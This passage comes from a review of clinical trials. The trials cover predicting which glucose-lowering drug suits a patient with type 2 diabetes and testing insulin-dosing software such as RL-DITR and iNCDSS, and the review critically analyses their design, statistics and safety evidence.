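That gap also includes chance variation. Suppose two drugs have the same effect on a woman, but illness, holidays and laboratory error make each HbA1c result vary around her usual level with a standard deviation of 3 mmol/mol. The gap between her two results then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 mmol/mol, and in nearly half of such patients one drug would look better by 3 mmol/mol or more. Across 350 patients, the same noise would typically move the average gap by only about 0.2 mmol/mol. A crossover trial with one period per drug therefore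 gives good evidence about groups of similar patients but weak evidence about any one of them. Mori and colleagues recommend trials in which each person takes at least one drug twice, to find out how far individuals truly differ. Researchers have done this for blood pressure drugs but not yet for glucose-lowering ones.

### TriMaster

TriMaster, the main crossover trial in this field, randomised 525 people at 24 British centres (Shields, Dennis and colleagues, 2022, *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*). Participants had an HbA1c above 58 mmol/mol on metformin, with or without a sulfonylurea, and a kidney filtration rate of at least 60 mL/min. Each was to take 16 weeks of sitagliptin (a DPP-4 inhibitor), 16 weeks of canagliflozin (an SGLT2 inhibitor) and 16 weeks of pioglitazone (a thiazolidinedione). Neither patients nor researchers knew which drug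 the capsules contained, and 458 people completed all three periods.

Many crossover trials leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug's effect can fade, but TriMaster did not. According to the trial's protocol, *TriMaster* (2020), such gaps had led more people to drop out of pilot studies because they tolerated the high glucose badly. The designers instead relied on each period being long enough for the previous drug's effect to fade. None of the three drugs lowers glucose for more than four weeks after the last dose, and HbA1c at week 16 mostly reflects the previous 8 to 12 weeks. Shields and colleagues found no sign that one drug's effect on HbA1c carried over into the next period, but they did find carryover for weight, which makes the weight results less reliable.

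The researchers hypothesised in advance that pioglitazone would do better relative to sitagliptin in people with a BMI above 30 than in those with a lower BMI. They also hypothesised that sitagliptin would do better relative to canagliflozin in people with a kidney filtration rate of 60 to 90 than in those above 90. Weaker kidneys reduce the effect of SGLT2 inhibitors such as canagliflozin. They also clear some DPP-4 inhibitors, including sitagliptin, more slowly, which leaves more of the drug in the blood.

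Across all participants, the three drugs gave almost the same average HbA1c: 59.6 mmol/mol on pioglitazone, 60.0 on sitagliptin and 60.6 on canagliflozin (p = 0.2). Clear differences appeared once the researchers split the participants by BMI and kidney function.

| Group | Participants | Average HbA1c on each drug (mmol/mol) | Advantage (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI 30 or below | 141 | Pioglitazone 59.7, sitagliptin 58.3 | Sitagliptin by 1.5 (0.0 to 2.9) |
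| BMI above 30 | 215 | Pioglitazone 59.0, sitagliptin 60.5 | Pioglitazone by 1.4 (0.2 to 2.7) |
| Filtration rate 60 to 90 | 163 | Sitagliptin 59.0, canagliflozin 60.7 | Sitagliptin by 1.7 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Filtration rate above 90 | 179 | Sitagliptin 60.6, canagliflozin 59.6 | Canagliflozin by 1.1 (−0.2 to 2.4) |

Both hypotheses held. The HbA1c difference between pioglitazone and sitagliptin changed by 2.9 mmol/mol between the BMI groups (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.8), and the difference between sitagliptin and canagliflozin changed by 2.9 mmol/mol between the kidney function groups (1.2 to 4.6).

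Based on the table, choosing the drug by BMI would lower average HbA1c by about 1.5 mmol/mol compared with giving everyone the wrong drug for their group, and by only 0.6 to 0.9 compared with giving everyone the same drug. For the first comparison, Shields and colleagues suggest a gain of about 3 mmol/mol (2.9), which they equate to about three years without needing another drug. Their figure is too high because it adds the heavier group's benefit to the slimmer group's, although each patient belongs to only one group. A model that uses exact values and several features could do better than a two-way split, because the differences between the drugs grew steadily towards the extremes of BMI and kidney function.

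TriMaster's main analyses included only people who had taken both drugs for at least 12 weeks and had taken at least 80% of their capsules. This was about two thirds of those randomised, so the results apply to people who can tolerate the drugs. Shields and colleagues calculated that the findings would lose statistical significance only if the missing participants showed a difference of about 3 mmol/mol in the opposite direction. The participants were also 73% male and 94% white, so TriMaster is a poor test of whether predictions hold for women or other ethnic groups.

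### Side effects and patients' preferences

Although average HbA1c was similar, the drugs had different side effects. Participants most often reported weight gain on pioglitazone; thirst, frequent urination and thrush on canagliflozin; and nausea or vomiting on sitagliptin. Choosing by BMI involves a trade-off. The heavier participants' glucose responded better to pioglitazone, but they weighed 1.9 kg more on it than on sitagliptin. The difference was 1.0 kg in the slimmer group.

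About 11% of participants reported hypoglycaemia on pioglitazone, 10% on sitagliptin and 6% on canagliflozin. The trial defined hypoglycaemia as an episode that the person could not treat alone. These rates are surprisingly high for drugs that rarely cause hypoglycaemia by themselves, but about half of the participants were also taking a sulfonylurea. There were 45 serious adverse events, and three participants died. The investigators judged that the study drugs caused none of these events.

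After the last treatment period, Shields, Angwin and colleagues asked participants to rank the drugs, first from experience alone and then after seeing their own HbA1c and weight on each (*Patient preference for second and third line therapies in type 2 diabetes*, 2022). In the final ranking, 38% preferred canagliflozin, 35% sitagliptin and 25% pioglitazone. Before the trial, 86% had rated weight as important, but only 45% chose the drug on which they weighed least.

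After seeing their results, 27% of participants changed their first choice, usually because of HbA1c. In the final ranking, 70% chose the drug that had given them their lowest HbA1c, compared with 53% beforehand. HbA1c was 4.6 mmol/mol lower on the preferred drug than on the others, but this probably exaggerates the real difference, because the lowest of three single readings is partly luck and participants chose after seeing those readings. The 2.2 mmol/mol difference based on the first ranking is a better estimate.

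Patients' preferences did not clearly follow the BMI groups. Among heavier participants, 49% ranked pioglitazone above sitagliptin, compared with 43% of slimmer ones (p = 0.2). Software that recommended pioglitazone to everyone with a BMI above 30 would have matched the preference of only about half of them. Shields and colleagues propose that patients try each suitable drug for a few months when a model predicts that no drug is clearly best, as often happens with the five-drug model. They acknowledge that this would not help with rare harms such as ketoacidosis, and they have not yet tested its long-term results.

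### The five-drug model in three trials

Dennis and colleagues used the TriMaster trial to test the model they had built from English records. For each participant and each pair of drugs, they identified the drug the model favoured and compared the participant's measured HbA1c on the two drugs. Over 1,063 comparisons, the model predicted that HbA1c would be 2.3 mmol/mol lower on average on the favoured drug, and the measured difference was 1.9 mmol/mol (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4). Each person could contribute up to three comparisons, so there were far fewer participants than comparisons.

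This benefit is much smaller than the 5.3 mmol/mol in the matched records. Mori and colleagues point out that the trial participants started with lower HbA1c, which leaves less room for improvement. The mix of drugs probably matters too. DPP-4 inhibitors worsened the comparison group's average result in the records, whereas sitagliptin, the DPP-4 inhibitor in TriMaster, did as well as the other drugs. The trial result is therefore closer to the value of tailoring the choice of drug to the patient. But always picking whichever drug in a pair had the lower trial average would have gained about 0.7 mmol/mol, which leaves roughly 1.2 mmol/mol from using the patient's own features.

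All three drugs lowered HbA1c more in the trials than in ordinary practice, so the researchers had to recalibrate the model. They corrected the average prediction for each drug and left the effects of BMI, kidney function and the other features unchanged.

This correction can change which drug ranks first. In an invented example, the model predicts that a woman will reach 62 mmol/mol on sitagliptin and 60 on canagliflozin. If matching the trial averages means lowering all sitagliptin predictions by 4 and all canagliflozin predictions by 1, hers become 58 and 59, and sitagliptin ranks first. The trial therefore tested how the gap between drugs varies with patients' features, but not the original averages, which also affect the ranking. Those averages may suit English general practice, where patients miss more doses, but the evidence for them comes from records. Whether they are right matters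 most for DPP-4 inhibitors such as sitagliptin. The model almost never ranked these drugs first in the English records, yet sitagliptin worked better than canagliflozin in TriMaster participants with slightly reduced kidney function.

The other two trials were multinational and parallel-arm. One compared the DPP-4 inhibitor linagliptin with the sulfonylurea glimepiride, and the other compared the SGLT2 inhibitor empagliflozin with glimepiride. Dennis and colleagues repeated the pairwise check they had run on the English records, using five groups of participants in each trial instead of ten. The predicted and measured differences in HbA1c after a year agreed well. This is encouraging because the model's training data on sulfonylureas came only from patients taking gliclazide. When a participant had no result at a year, the analysis used the last one available, which may differ from the result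 after a full year of treatment.

Together, the three trials cover five of the ten possible pairs of drug classes. None compares thiazolidinediones with sulfonylureas, and none compares GLP-1 receptor agonists, the model's most frequent first choice, with any other class. In its summary of the study, the American College of Physicians (2025) noted the lack of trial data comparing GLP-1 receptor agonists with another active drug.

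The closest trial evidence is on sex differences. *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists* (2024) found that men and women responded differently to GLP-1 receptor agonists in patient records from England, and found the same pattern in trial data for 389 people on liraglutide and 1,682 on albiglutide. These data do not show how much better the drugs work than another class in the same kind of patient.

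### Clusters, genetic scores and trees

The best-known alternative to predicting drug response directly is to sort people with type 2 diabetes into clusters. Mori and colleagues describe a Swedish scheme with four clusters: severe insulin-deficient, severe insulin-resistant, obesity-related and age-related diabetes. A program assigns each person to the nearest cluster using HbA1c, BMI, age at diagnosis, and estimates of insulin production and resistance from fasting blood tests. Clusters are easy to explain, but many people fall near a boundary. Mori and colleagues give the example of two women who differ only by half a point of BMI and are assigned to different clusters. In a German study, almost a quarter of people changed cluster within five years.

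In *To Cluster or Not to Cluster*, Güdemann, Angwin and colleagues (2026) compared four approaches in 309 TriMaster participants who had taken all three drugs. They tested clusters, direct prediction from routine features, genetic scores and a tree-based method. Each genetic score adds up many small inherited effects on one process, such as insulin production. The tree-based method places patients on a branching map according to how similar they are.

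Direct prediction performed best. The drugs it selected gave a significant benefit in all three drug pairs, and choosing treatment this way lowered HbA1c by an extra 2.9 mmol/mol, or 0.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.8 mmol/mol). Choosing by cluster lowered it by an extra 1.7 mmol/mol, or 0.16 percentage points (0.8 to 2.7 mmol/mol). The intervals overlap, so the size of the difference between the methods is uncertain. Clusters were strongly associated with differences in response overall, but there was a significant benefit in only one comparison, between canagliflozin and pioglitazone in the severe insulin-resistant cluster (p = 0.005).

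Mori and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of clusters and direct prediction that had a similar result. Researchers developed both approaches on data from one trial of metformin, sulfonylureas and thiazolidinediones and tested them on data from another. Direct prediction lowered HbA1c by an extra 3.9 mmol/mol, compared with 1.8 for clusters.

The tree-based method showed no association with treatment response, and only two of the eight genetic scores were modestly associated with differences in response between drugs. People with a higher score for lipodystrophy, a problem with storing fat, responded better to canagliflozin than to pioglitazone, and those with a higher score for one form of impaired insulin production responded better to pioglitazone than to sitagliptin. These findings are weak evidence because eight scores and three drug pairs allow 24 tests, of which about one would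 reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and because a sample of 309 is small for a genetic study. *Genetic and Clinical Determinants of Variation in Drug Response* (2026), which used Scottish and UK Biobank patients, found links between genetic scores and response to particular drug classes, but concluded that clinical features are currently the foundation for choosing treatment.

The comparison by Güdemann and colleagues used HbA1c after four months, which favours a model designed to predict HbA1c, and several of that model's developers took part. Supporters of clusters are usually more interested in preventing heart and kidney damage, which a four-month trial cannot measure.

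### From better predictions to better health

Randomised evidence now supports using routine features to predict relative HbA1c response among four of the five drug classes. However, in all these trials, drugs were assigned at random and researchers applied the model afterwards, so the trials cannot show whether patients' health would improve if doctors saw the model's rankings before prescribing. That also depends on whether doctors follow the advice, whether patients keep taking the drug, and what harm it causes. Mori and colleagues propose a trial that randomises healthcare providers to use the algorithm or not. Dennis and colleagues agree that a clinical trial would strengthen the case for the model, but note that clinics have rarely waited for one before adopting a prediction tool.

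## Trials of software that recommends insulin doses

The effect of an insulin dose is visible within hours, so researchers can test dosing software on patients in days or weeks. Several groups have run randomized trials comparing the software with other ways of setting doses. Nobody has yet done this for the drug-choice models. In the most relevant trial, hospital patients whose doses came from software trained on past records spent about as much time in the target glucose range as patients whose doses came from senior endocrinologists. But doctors approved the software's doses, and the trial followed 149 people for only five days, so it is much better evidence about average glucose than about rare, severe harm.

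### RL-DITR, a policy trained on a simulated patient

RL-DITR, a reinforcement learning program that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, was an early system of this kind. They built it from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes who had received insulin on the endocrinology wards of two Shanghai hospitals. The program divides each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. For each period it takes in glucose readings, insulin doses, other drugs, diagnoses, laboratory results and symptoms that a language model extracted from the doctors' notes.

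RL-DITR has two parts, a patient model and a policy. The patient model uses a patient's current state and an insulin dose to predict the next glucose reading and whether it will fall between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The policy chooses the dose, from 1 to 40 units. During training, the policy chooses a dose, the patient model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats. The policy can therefore be trained on simulated doses that no doctor would risk giving a real person. To plan the following day, the program simulates seven steps ahead, keeps the ten best-scoring dose sequences at each step and recommends the best one.

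A plan made this way depends on the accuracy of the simulation. In patients not used for training, predicted glucose was off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), so someone with a comfortable predicted level of 100 mg/dL could easily be at 62. The model may also be less accurate for doses that doctors did not give, and confounding by indication could make its predictions wrong about how a larger dose would affect a particular patient.

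The reward is a score between −1 and 1 for each glucose reading. The formula printed in the paper seems to have a misplaced bracket. In its standard form, where b is the reading in mg/dL, the score for readings of 70 or more is:

reward = 1 − 10 × [1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]² ÷ 7.75, but never less than −1

This reward reaches its maximum of 1 at about 112 mg/dL, falls to roughly 0 at 180, and is −1 from about 220 upwards. Every reading below 70 also scores −1. A reading of 65, which a glass of juice would correct, therefore gets the same score as a reading of 30, which could leave the patient unconscious, and the same score as a reading of 220. Suppose one dose has a 10% chance of taking a patient to 65, and a larger dose has a 10% chance of taking the same patient to 35. If the two doses do equally well the rest of the time, they get the same expected reward.

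In addition to using the reward, Wang and colleagues penalised the policy during training for departing from the dose the doctor had given. This keeps the recommendations within the range that doctors usually prescribe, and probably protects against overdose better than the reward does.

### What an error of 1.1 units means

The paper's headline figure is an average dose error of 1.10 units compared with what the patients' doctors had given, across 42,037 doses in the test records. This measures how closely the program imitates doctors, not how well the doses controlled glucose.

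In a second test, the researchers asked three experienced endocrinologists to agree on the right dose at 226 points in the care of 40 patients. The program's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior doctors. This is a better test because the panel had not treated the patients and the program was compared with other doctors, though the standard was still expert opinion.

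A few doses can also be dangerously wrong even when the average error is small. If 99 doses are wrong by 1 unit and one is wrong by 11, the average error is 1.1 units. In the panel test, 81% of the program's recommendations changed the dose in the same direction as the panel and came within 20% of the panel's figure. The other 19%, about 42 doses, differed from the panel's figure by more than 20% or changed the dose in a different direction. Some of these differences may have been trivial, since 20% of a 4-unit dose is less than 1 unit.

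Wang and colleagues also report that patients had better glucose control when the dose they received was close to the one the program would have recommended. This pattern could appear even if following the program made no difference, because patients with steady glucose are easier to control and their doses are easier to predict.

In a blinded comparison of 40 cases from another hospital, a panel preferred the program's plan to the treating doctors' plan about 65% of the time. Like the endocrinologists who reviewed AIDA's recommendations, the panel judged doses on paper.

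### Sixteen patients without a control group

The program then went into use on a ward, where 16 inpatients received its recommended doses for up to five days unless their doctor rejected them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL) between the first and last 24 hours. Time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

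These patients had come into hospital because their glucose was too high. They ate standard meals at regular times, and staff checked their glucose seven times a day and gave them their insulin. Their readings would probably have improved under any competent doctor. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues used published studies and their own hospital's data to estimate that clinicians' usual adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, exactly the fall they later observed with the program. The trial shows that the program can run on a ward without obvious trouble, but gives no reason to think it did better than the doctors would have.

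### Which algorithm the randomised trial tested

Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai also led a randomised trial of a different program, iNCDSS, which Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. Readers could easily mistake it for a test of RL-DITR, because the two papers share several authors and the two trials overlapped in 2022.

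iNCDSS and RL-DITR are different programs. The trial's *Study protocol* states that iNCDSS uses XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its training records end in October 2018. For details of the program, Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes an XGBoost model trained on 38,406 insulin doses given to 3,275 patients. According to a registry entry on MedPath, the hospital set up iNCDSS in 2019, well before it installed RL-DITR. So the best trial evidence for learned insulin dosing comes from the simpler program, and no randomised trial of RL-DITR appears to have been published.

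XGBoost is used here to learn what dose an experienced doctor would give a patient with a given set of readings, without a reward or a simulated patient. Its stated purpose in the protocol is to mimic senior endocrinologists. On test records, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 6.9%. The program can be expected to do about as well as the doctors it copies, but it has no obvious way of doing better, except by being more consistent.

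Chen and colleagues had first tried iNCDSS on 23 inpatients for a week. Average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L (203 to 142 mg/dL), but that study had no control group either.

### The iNCDSS trial

Between October 2021 and September 2022, Ying and colleagues screened 305 people at three Shanghai hospitals and randomised 149, 75 to the software group and 74 to the comparison group. All had type 2 diabetes with an HbA1c between 7% and 11%, and had been admitted to an endocrinology ward to control their glucose. Their average age was 64 and their average HbA1c was 9.0%.

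On the first day, a doctor chose the type of insulin and the starting dose for every patient. For the next five days, iNCDSS read the records of patients in the software group and recommended doses for the following 24 hours, which a doctor reviewed on the morning round. In the comparison group, one of three endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses over the same five days. These three doctors also co-wrote the paper, so they had every reason to take care, and ordinary ward doctors would have been an easier standard to match.

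Finger-prick tests before meals and at bedtime guided the doses in both groups. All patients also wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor their doctors used its readings during the trial. The researchers used them afterwards to calculate time in range, so the main result did not depend on anyone's judgement.

| Share of time with glucose at | Software | Senior doctors | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
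|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL (in range) | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| 181 to 250 mg/dL | 15.7% | 18.2% | −2.5 (−6.3 to 1.3) |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0% (median) | 0% (median) | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.4) |

In this noninferiority trial, the researchers decided in advance to accept the software as no worse than the doctors if they could rule out a loss of more than 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points (39 minutes a day) to a gain of 8.0 points (nearly two hours), so the software met this criterion. Because the interval includes zero, the trial does not show that the software was better than the doctors.

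Two other results favoured the software, but they are weak evidence. Glucose before breakfast was 131 mg/dL in the software group and 142 in the doctors' group (p = 0.04), but this was one of many secondary measures, and one or two of those could easily differ by chance. The software group also received less insulin, a median of 27 units a day compared with 30, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients' starting doses.

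Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis or a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL.

### Why doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations

Doctors in the trial adopted 98.9% of the software's recommendations and rejected eight. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors accepted the software. Ten doctors who used it rated it 4.4 out of 5 for safety and 4.2 for saving time.

The high acceptance rate makes the trial easier to interpret, because patients mostly received the doses the software recommended. If doctors had changed a third of the doses, the result would have depended as much on their skill as on the software.

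Doctors rejected only eight recommendations, but the software issued about two per patient per day, so the same rejection rate on a service with 100 such patients would mean about two rejections a day. Having a doctor review the doses makes little difference if these rejections only reflect doctors' preferences. But if even a few of the rejected doses are overdoses, the good safety record depended on both the software and the doctors, and a hospital that dropped the daily review could not count on the same result.

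A rate close to 100% could also result from busy doctors approving the doses without checking them, an example of automation bias. The trial cannot distinguish this from well-founded trust because it included no deliberately wrong recommendations. Zhongshan Hospital has since completed a study that does include them, according to MedPath's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*. Earlier results with RL-DITR give some reason for concern. When Wang and colleagues had doctors review a set of the program's plans twice, at least two weeks apart, the doctors adopted 77.5% of them the second time, considerably more than the first. Working with the program had made them more willing to follow it, whether or not they had good evidence that its doses were right.

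The trial had a second safeguard that an ordinary ward would lack. If a patient's finger-prick reading fell below 54 mg/dL or rose above 360 mg/dL, two independent chief physicians had to review the software's regimen. If they disagreed with it, the patient left the trial and went back to treatment by doctors.

### The patients the trial left out

The trial excluded people with:

- ketoacidosis or a hyperosmolar state, the two main emergencies caused by high glucose
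- severe heart, liver or kidney disease
- severe infection, severe swelling or poor circulation in the limbs
- planned surgery during the hospital stay
- any psychiatric or psychological illness
- a BMI of 45 or more
- pregnancy, or a baby they were breastfeeding
- difficulty in following the trial's procedures

The researchers also stopped patients' sulfonylureas, which removed another cause of hypoglycaemia. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover patients on steroids, patients on medical nutrition such as tube feeding, or patients with glucose raised by acute illness.

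Many of these exclusions are standard and sensible for a first randomised trial, but they remove most of the situations in which hospital insulin dosing goes badly wrong. Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so a dose that was safe one day can be too much the next. Infection and steroids raise insulin needs, which fall again when the infection clears or the steroids stop. A surgical patient may miss meals at short notice. Someone who is confused or severely depressed may not eat, or may not report feeling shaky. A program trained on stable patients in endocrinology wards has had few examples of these changes. RL-DITR has the same gap because its developers excluded patients on steroids from the training records.

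The trial's patients also differ from those who might gain most because they were on a specialist ward, which already has endocrinologists. Software that matches those doctors saves time but adds little else. On a surgical ward or in a small hospital, the software might well improve on the doses patients now get, but the doctor checking those doses would also be less likely to notice a bad one. The Zhongshan group registered a randomised trial of 140 patients on general wards, which Decentrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* listed as still recruiting in August 2025. That trial will be more informative about ordinary hospital care than a larger repeat of the first.

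### Systems that follow fixed rules

Some of the largest improvements came from programs that were not trained on other patients' records. Doctors have long adjusted insulin by simple rules, which a computer can apply reliably every day. Wang and colleagues used one such rule for comparison. It raises a once-daily insulin dose by 2 units if the morning glucose is 110 to 139 mg/dL, by 4 units if it is 140 to 179, and by 6 units if it is 180 or more. It leaves the dose unchanged from 80 to 109 and lowers it by 2 units below 80.

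A 2023 American trial led by Nayak used an Amazon Alexa speaker to recommend insulin doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, describes it. For eight weeks, 39 adults with type 2 diabetes either told the speaker their morning glucose and heard their next dose, or had their clinicians adjust their insulin in the usual way. The software interpreted speech, but the doses came from fixed rules that clinicians had approved.

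The speaker group reached a stable, suitable dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the usual-care group had not reached one after 56 days. Fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL in the speaker group and rose by 23 mg/dL in the usual-care group. This is probably because doses changed more often with the speaker, an average of 7.3 times compared with 1.6 times without it. Almost any sensible dosing rule, if applied, will help a patient who would otherwise stay on too low a dose for two months. The patients reported their own readings, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but misreporting is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

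A University of Virginia trial used glucose sensors in place of reported readings. It randomised 30 adults with type 2 diabetes who took one long-acting insulin injection a day, in a 2:1 ratio, to the algorithm or finger-prick testing, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The effect and safety of a novel CGM based titration algorithm*. Each week, the algorithm analysed the previous two weeks of sensor data and recommended a dose. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, time in range had risen from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% with finger-prick testing. The gain with the algorithm was 16 percentage points larger, equivalent to almost four hours a day.

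The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) lists the algorithm's three components as a glucose level to base the dose on, a personal target and a safety feature for hypoglycaemia. It doesn't mention training on patient records, so the algorithm appears to be a fixed formula applied to each person's own readings. The clinical team reviewed the algorithm's doses. The control group's doses also came from an algorithm, and a doctor checked the weekly changes, so the trial compared two formulas that used different data.

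The sensor itself may account for part of the benefit, because patients in the control group wore one whose readings they could not see. *CGM beats finger-prick testing in T2DM insulin trial* (Koehn, 2026) describes another trial, in which 303 people on insulin adjusted their own doses using either a visible sensor or finger-prick tests. After 16 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.8% in both groups to 8.0% with the sensor and 8.7% without it. People who can see their glucose rise after a meal may eat differently, regardless of what a formula recommends.

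Novo Nordisk funded the Virginia trial and makes the insulin used in it. The company gains when more people take insulin at full doses, although this does not make the result wrong, and sensors recorded the outcome. The trial had only 30 participants, so other researchers need to repeat it. The university's announcement gives no figures for hypoglycaemia, which is the main thing to know about a program that raises insulin doses.

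Another program, d-Nav, adjusts insulin doses every one to four weeks based on patterns in glucose readings. Ying and colleagues cite a 2019 trial in which patients had better glucose control when health professionals used d-Nav than when health professionals did not.

### Does learning add anything to a good formula?

Two British-led trials in type 1 diabetes compared a learned program with a fixed one, which the voice assistant and iNCDSS trials did not do. Both tested calculators that recommend mealtime insulin doses using case-based reasoning, in which the program looks up similar earlier meals and adjusts its advice based on how they turned out. Each trial compared this kind of calculator with an ordinary one whose formula does not adapt. Rodrigues and colleagues report the results of both trials.

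The first calculator, ABC4D, gave no advantage. Daytime time in range changed by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and by 1.9 with the ordinary calculator (p = 0.53). Patients accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and often took less insulin than ABC4D advised. The learned doses may therefore have been no better, or patients may not have followed them closely enough for a benefit to show. Patients using the second calculator, PEPPER, spent 62.5% of the time in range, compared with 58.4% for the comparator, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). That trial stopped early because the manufacturer discontinued a device it depended on, and many participants had dropped out.

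These results do not settle whether iNCDSS would do better than well-designed rules for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose doses depend on much more than the last few meals. A fair test would randomise patients between the two methods, with the same staff and the same schedule of daily review. If the methods did equally well, a hospital would have good reason to prefer the rules, since a pharmacist can read them and see in advance what they will recommend. Until someone runs that trial, daily attention to the dose is a better-supported explanation for good results than machine learning.

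A completed trial may soon add evidence on outpatients. *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System* (NCT07291804), run by a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, compared an "intelligent" dosing system with usual care in 140 adults starting a long-acting insulin. No results appear to have been published, and it is unclear from the registry summary whether the system learned from records or follows fixed rules.

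### Testing the claim that these systems are safe

In October 2026, Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin management with 321 participants in total. They found no trial reports of severe hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis or other serious events attributed to the software. They conclude in the abstract that the evidence suggests such systems are safe, but at the end of the paper they describe only acceptable short-term safety in the settings studied.

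The seven trials tested very different things.

| Software | People randomised | Time on the software | What happens to the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS | 149 | 5 days, in half of them | A doctor approves it |
| Voice assistant | 39 | 8 weeks, in about half of them | The patient injects it |
| ABC4D | 37 | 12 weeks | The patient accepts or changes it |
| PEPPER | 50 | 12 weeks | The patient accepts or changes it |
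| AIDANET | 6 | 7 days | A pump delivers it |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | 15 | 20 hours | A pump delivers it |
| Exercise-aware pump system | 25 | 76 hours | A pump delivers it |

Three of the seven trials tested automated insulin delivery systems, whose safety record is weak evidence about software that only recommends doses. Only the iNCDSS trial tested software that learned from other patients' records and gave its advice to a clinician. It was also the only trial the reviewers judged to have a low risk of bias.

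The review also omits *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control*, in which Liu, Cai and colleagues tested a learned mealtime program in type 2 diabetes. Another omission is ADVICE4U, which Nimri, Battelino and colleagues published in 2020. In that trial, specialist doctors or software that its developers describe as AI-based adjusted the pump settings of 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes for six months. The software was noninferior to the doctors for time in range. Including ADVICE4U would have strengthened the review because it lasted longer than any of the seven trials covered.

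The larger problem is how little time patients spent using the software in the seven trials. If every participant had completed their trial, the total would be about 25 years. More than four fifths of that comes from the two mealtime calculators, and about one year comes from iNCDSS. Even if it made sense to pool such different systems, no severe events in 25 patient-years would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per 100 patients a year.

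For a single trial, dividing three by the number of patients gives an approximate upper limit. The exact limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no events in n patients falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, the upper limit p is 3.9%, so the trial cannot rule out that the software causes a severe event in about 1 patient in 25 over five days. For the 16 patients who used RL-DITR, the limit is 17%, or about 1 in 6. Both programs closely follow doctors' habits, so the true rates are probably far lower, but this is a judgement based on how the programs work, and the trials did not show it.

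A control group does not help much when events are this rare. Suppose that 1% of patients have a severe event under doctors' dosing and that the software doubles this to 2%. There would still be a 22% chance of seeing no events among 75 patients on the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual level of significance, a trial would need:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

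The iNCDSS trial had about a thirtieth of that number. Detecting smaller increases, or harm confined to patients with weak kidneys, would take many more participants. A 1% rate is plausible for a longer trial, since ReachMD reports two severe hypoglycaemic events among the roughly 100 control patients in the 303-patient sensor study.

Glucose sensors give a more sensitive, though indirect, measure of safety because every patient contributes hundreds of readings, even when nothing goes wrong. In the iNCDSS trial, the confidence interval for time below 54 mg/dL rules out an average increase of more than 0.4 percentage points, or about 6 minutes a day. This is the trial's best safety evidence, and it makes it unlikely that the software generally recommends too much insulin. It is weaker evidence about a single large error, such as a dose ten times too high after a typing mistake in the record,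 because one night of low glucose in one patient would barely change the average for 75 patients.

A much larger trial at Sun Yat-sen University is under way or has recently finished. FindATrial's *AI-guided insulin dosing for hospitalized adults with type 2 diabetes* lists a plan to randomise 400 hospital patients on insulin pumps to doses from a neural network or from doctors. Tundra Space gives the expected completion date as June 2026. If half of the patients use the software and none of them has a severe event, the upper limit on the rate of severe events will fall from 3.9% to 1.5%, but a doubling of the rate from 1% to 2% could still go unnoticed.

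## Drug-choice tools tried in ordinary care

A drug-choice tool helps only if it changes what doctors prescribe, however accurate its predictions are. Even a crude reminder could do a lot of good if doctors had been forgetting a useful drug. To find out how much a tool helps in practice, researchers have to compare clinics that have it with clinics that do not.

### The iDiabetes trial in Scotland

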